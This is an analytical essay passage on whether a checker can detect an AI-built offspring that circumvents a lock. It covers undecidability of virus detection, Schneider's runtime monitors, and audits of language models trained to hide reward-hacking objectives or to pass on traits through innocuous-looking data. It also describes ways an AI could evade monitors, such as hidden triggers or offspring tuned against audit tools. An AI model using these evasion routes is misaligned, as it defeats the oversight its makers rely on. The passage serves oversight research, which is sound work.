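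A particular virus may be easy to detect. Cohen's example virus puts 1234567 on the first line of each program it infects, so a computer can protect itself by refusing to run any program that starts with that line. An attacker who learns of this can change the marker to 123456. The search for L has the same weakness, except that M gets past it by adding the expected text instead of removing it.

Detecting viruses by behaviour requires a definition of legitimate behaviour, because viruses use the same system services as other programs. For example, a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, is a virus by Cohen's definition if it compiles a new version of itself. It does this only when given certain inputs, and he argues that a detector would have to judge those inputs by their appearance. He concludes that precise detection by behaviour is also undecidable.

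This argument is looser than the one about appearance. A guard could stop every program from modifying another without judging any inputs. It could not block viruses while allowing compilers, partly because the definition groups them together. The makers had the same problem with the display test, which did the same thing in four warehouses for different reasons.

Cohen also describes a compiler, designed by Ken Thompson, that shows why it matters which code C reads. The compiler adds a secret way for its author to log in when it compiles a computer's login program, and it adds the instructions for making both additions when it compiles a new version of itself. Neither program's source code contains anything suspicious. If M supplied the compiler, C could therefore read every line of Q's source code and still miss what the compiled program does. C would have to inspect the compiled program,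 or compile the source code with a compiler that M had not influenced.

In 1983 Cohen tested a virus on a working Unix computer, with the administrators' permission. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) reports that the virus took eight hours to write and that he hid it in a new program for displaying files. In each of five attacks, it gave him full rights over the system within an hour, and once within five minutes. It added less than half a second to the running time of infected programs, and nobody noticed. Users didn't know how the program carrying the virus normally performed, because that program was new. C has the same problem with every offspring, because there is no earlier record of how the offspring behaves.

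Besides examining a program's code and behaviour, the makers could keep a record of its ancestry. Cohen considers attaching to each file a *flow list* of all the users who have affected it, with every output inheriting the lists of its inputs. A similar list could mark everything that M has influenced, including programs written by M's offspring. But exact tracing takes too much computation, and cautious estimates include users who didn't affect the file. Cohen expects a system that relies on such estimates to become less and less usable for sharing. In a warehouse where M plans every delivery, nearly everything would soon be marked as influenced by M.

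### What a finite number of tests can establish

Suppose C can't read Q's code and can only test it by giving it a million parcel codes, and Q plans a route for each. Some other program would give the same million answers but write to the score when given a new code. As with Agarwal's nine tests of threshold systems, C must give both programs the same verdict, so a sound C must refuse both. More tests don't help if there are always more inputs to try.

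Random tests can support a weaker conclusion. If C draws 3,000 parcels at random from ordinary traffic and Q handles all of them properly, C can be 95 per cent confident that Q misbehaves on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such parcels. At 100 parcels a day, that rate would still allow about one false score every ten days. The estimate also assumes that future parcels resemble past ones, so M could defeat it with a trigger that ordinary traffic never contains.

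Agarwal's trilemma is that no checker can be sound, complete and *tractable* at the same time. A tractable checker reaches a verdict in a time bounded by a fixed power of the system's size. She gives two reasons for the trilemma. The first, which she calls a computation barrier, is that working out a system's behaviour from its description can take too long, or be impossible if the system can run any program. The second, an information barrier, is that a tractable checker has time for only a limited number of tests.

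Her proof of the information barrier has a gap. She defines a checker as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes that two systems with the same test results must get the same verdict. A checker that reads the code can tell them apart. The gap also affects her claim that the two barriers are independent. To support that claim, she supposes that the computation barrier is gone and that a sound, complete and tractable checker exists, then contradicts this by arguing that the checker would still be incomplete.

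The computation barrier alone is enough to establish the trilemma, because if no sound and complete checker is tractable, no checker has all three properties. Agarwal overstates this barrier by applying it to every non-trivial property of a neural network, since C can learn how a network routes one particular parcel by running it once. But the barrier does hold for questions such as whether *any* parcel code would make a network write to the score, provided that no fast method exists for all NP-complete problems. Her claim that a checker can always have two of the three properties also needs qualifying, because for systems that can run any program, no checker that always reaches a verdict is both sound and complete, however long it takes.

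Her two barriers are still a good description of the difference between testing Q and reading it.

### Watching an offspring while it runs

The makers could also keep monitoring Q after it starts. Like the guard that blocks writes to the score, a monitor doesn't have to predict anything, so it can let Q_T plan routes and stop it only if Q_T tries to write to the score.

In 2000 Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor could enforce. His monitor observes the steps of a single run and can stop the program, but it has no information about the future or about other ways the run might have gone. It can enforce a rule only if:

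1. the rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other possible runs;
2. a run that has broken the rule can't make up for it later;
3. any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a *safety property*, which requires that some bad event never happens, such as the opening of a certain file. A ban on leaking information is not a safety property, because whether one quantity reveals another depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. Nor is a rule that nobody should wait forever, because however long someone has waited, the wait might still end.

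Under the effect definition of circumvention, the result depends on what L is for. "Q never writes to M's score" and "no parcel counts twice" are both safety properties. Enforcing the second would stop the robot that keeps carrying the same parcel past the scanner, but the monitor would have to remember every parcel it had seen, so its memory would need to grow. Schneider accepts that some safety properties require this, but he expects the rules people need in practice to require little memory.

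The makers may have installed L to keep deliveries going, but "deliveries never stop for good" is not a safety property. They could set a deadline instead, such as at least one delivery every day. That is a safety property, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because time would keep passing after it stopped Q. Schneider gives the same reason why no monitor of this kind can guarantee access to a resource within a set number of seconds. David Basin and colleagues (2012) refine his theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. A monitor that could start a backup planner whenever Q stalled would protect deliveries better than one that could only switch Q off.

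Under the counterfactual definition, circumvention depends on whether M would have built Q without the lock, in a run that never took place. A monitor of M therefore cannot enforce a ban on circumvention in that sense. It could enforce a stricter rule that M must build nothing, but this would stop M from building anything useful.

Under the intention definition, a monitor that sees only M's actions can't distinguish a mind that writes the display test to check the displays from one that writes it to get a higher score. If the monitor could also read M's reasons as M formed them, a decision to cheat would be an event at a particular moment, and a rule against it would be a safety property. However, in its mouse experiments, *Discovering Agents* identifies a reason by how the mouse would have acted if the cheese had been elsewhere. If having a reason consists in how M would act in other circumstances,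 no single run contains M's reasons.

All this assumes that the monitor can stop Q, that Q can't tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor observes every relevant step. Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages has to cover every way of sending them, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The monitor may be unable to observe or stop an offspring on somebody else's computer.

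The makers can also build the monitor into Q by inserting a check before each instruction that matters. Schneider and a colleague made prototypes that did this for Intel machine code and Java. C could then search Q's text for the checks, which would be much more informative than searching for a copy of L. The scheduler would fail because it has no checks between its instructions and the score. The method works only if Q can't jump past a check or write new instructions without one. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later gave a precise account of what rewriting a program can enforce and corrected problems in the earlier account of monitors.

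### Experiments with language models

If Q is a neural network, C can have all of Q's parameters and still find nothing in them that looks like an instruction. We therefore partly need experiments to find out whether having the parameters helps an investigator.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic carried out one such experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the objective of getting high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where the scores were mistaken. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective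 and not just a set of habits. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it.

This is some evidence that behaviour alone shows less than behaviour together with code and training records. But only one team worked under the restriction, and the other three had both the parameters and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered. The training data also included documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit, and a creator that wanted to hide an offspring's purpose would try not to leave such documents behind. Finally, the teams examined only a guilty model, so the experiment gives no rate of false alarms,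 which matters because C also has to clear innocent ones.

*AuditBench* (2026) covers more cases, with 56 language models each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with various sets of tools, and did best with tools that needed no access to the parameters, especially ones that used another model to produce a wide range of questions. Tools for examining the parameters sometimes helped, but less. The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour, and more thorough training against confession made the behaviour harder to find.

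So having the parameters doesn't guarantee an advantage, at least with present tools. In both studies, people planted the behaviour and chose how to conceal it. An M that knew which tools C used could adjust its offspring until they passed, and neither study measured how well the tools would work on offspring adjusted this way.

M might also produce an offspring by training a new model on data M had written. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that such data can pass on traits it never mentions. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a student, a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before the training and about 60 per cent afterwards.

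In another experiment, training on insecure code had made the teacher generally hostile and untrustworthy. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students trained on other models' numbers.

Nobody could have found the student's preference for owls by reading the numbers, but asking for its favourite animal revealed it at once. The researchers knew what to ask, though, while C would have to think of the right question without knowing which traits its offspring had inherited.

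The teachers weren't trying to hide anything, so these experiments bear most directly on traits passed on by accident. An M that wanted a higher score might pass on that wish just by training an offspring on its own work, although Cloud and colleagues did not test that wish. A creator that meant to pass it on could do so the same way, and the data would look as harmless as a list of numbers.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different original models. The makers could therefore require M to train its offspring from a model unrelated to its own. That would block most inheritance of this kind, but M could still write data that would train any model to pursue a higher score.
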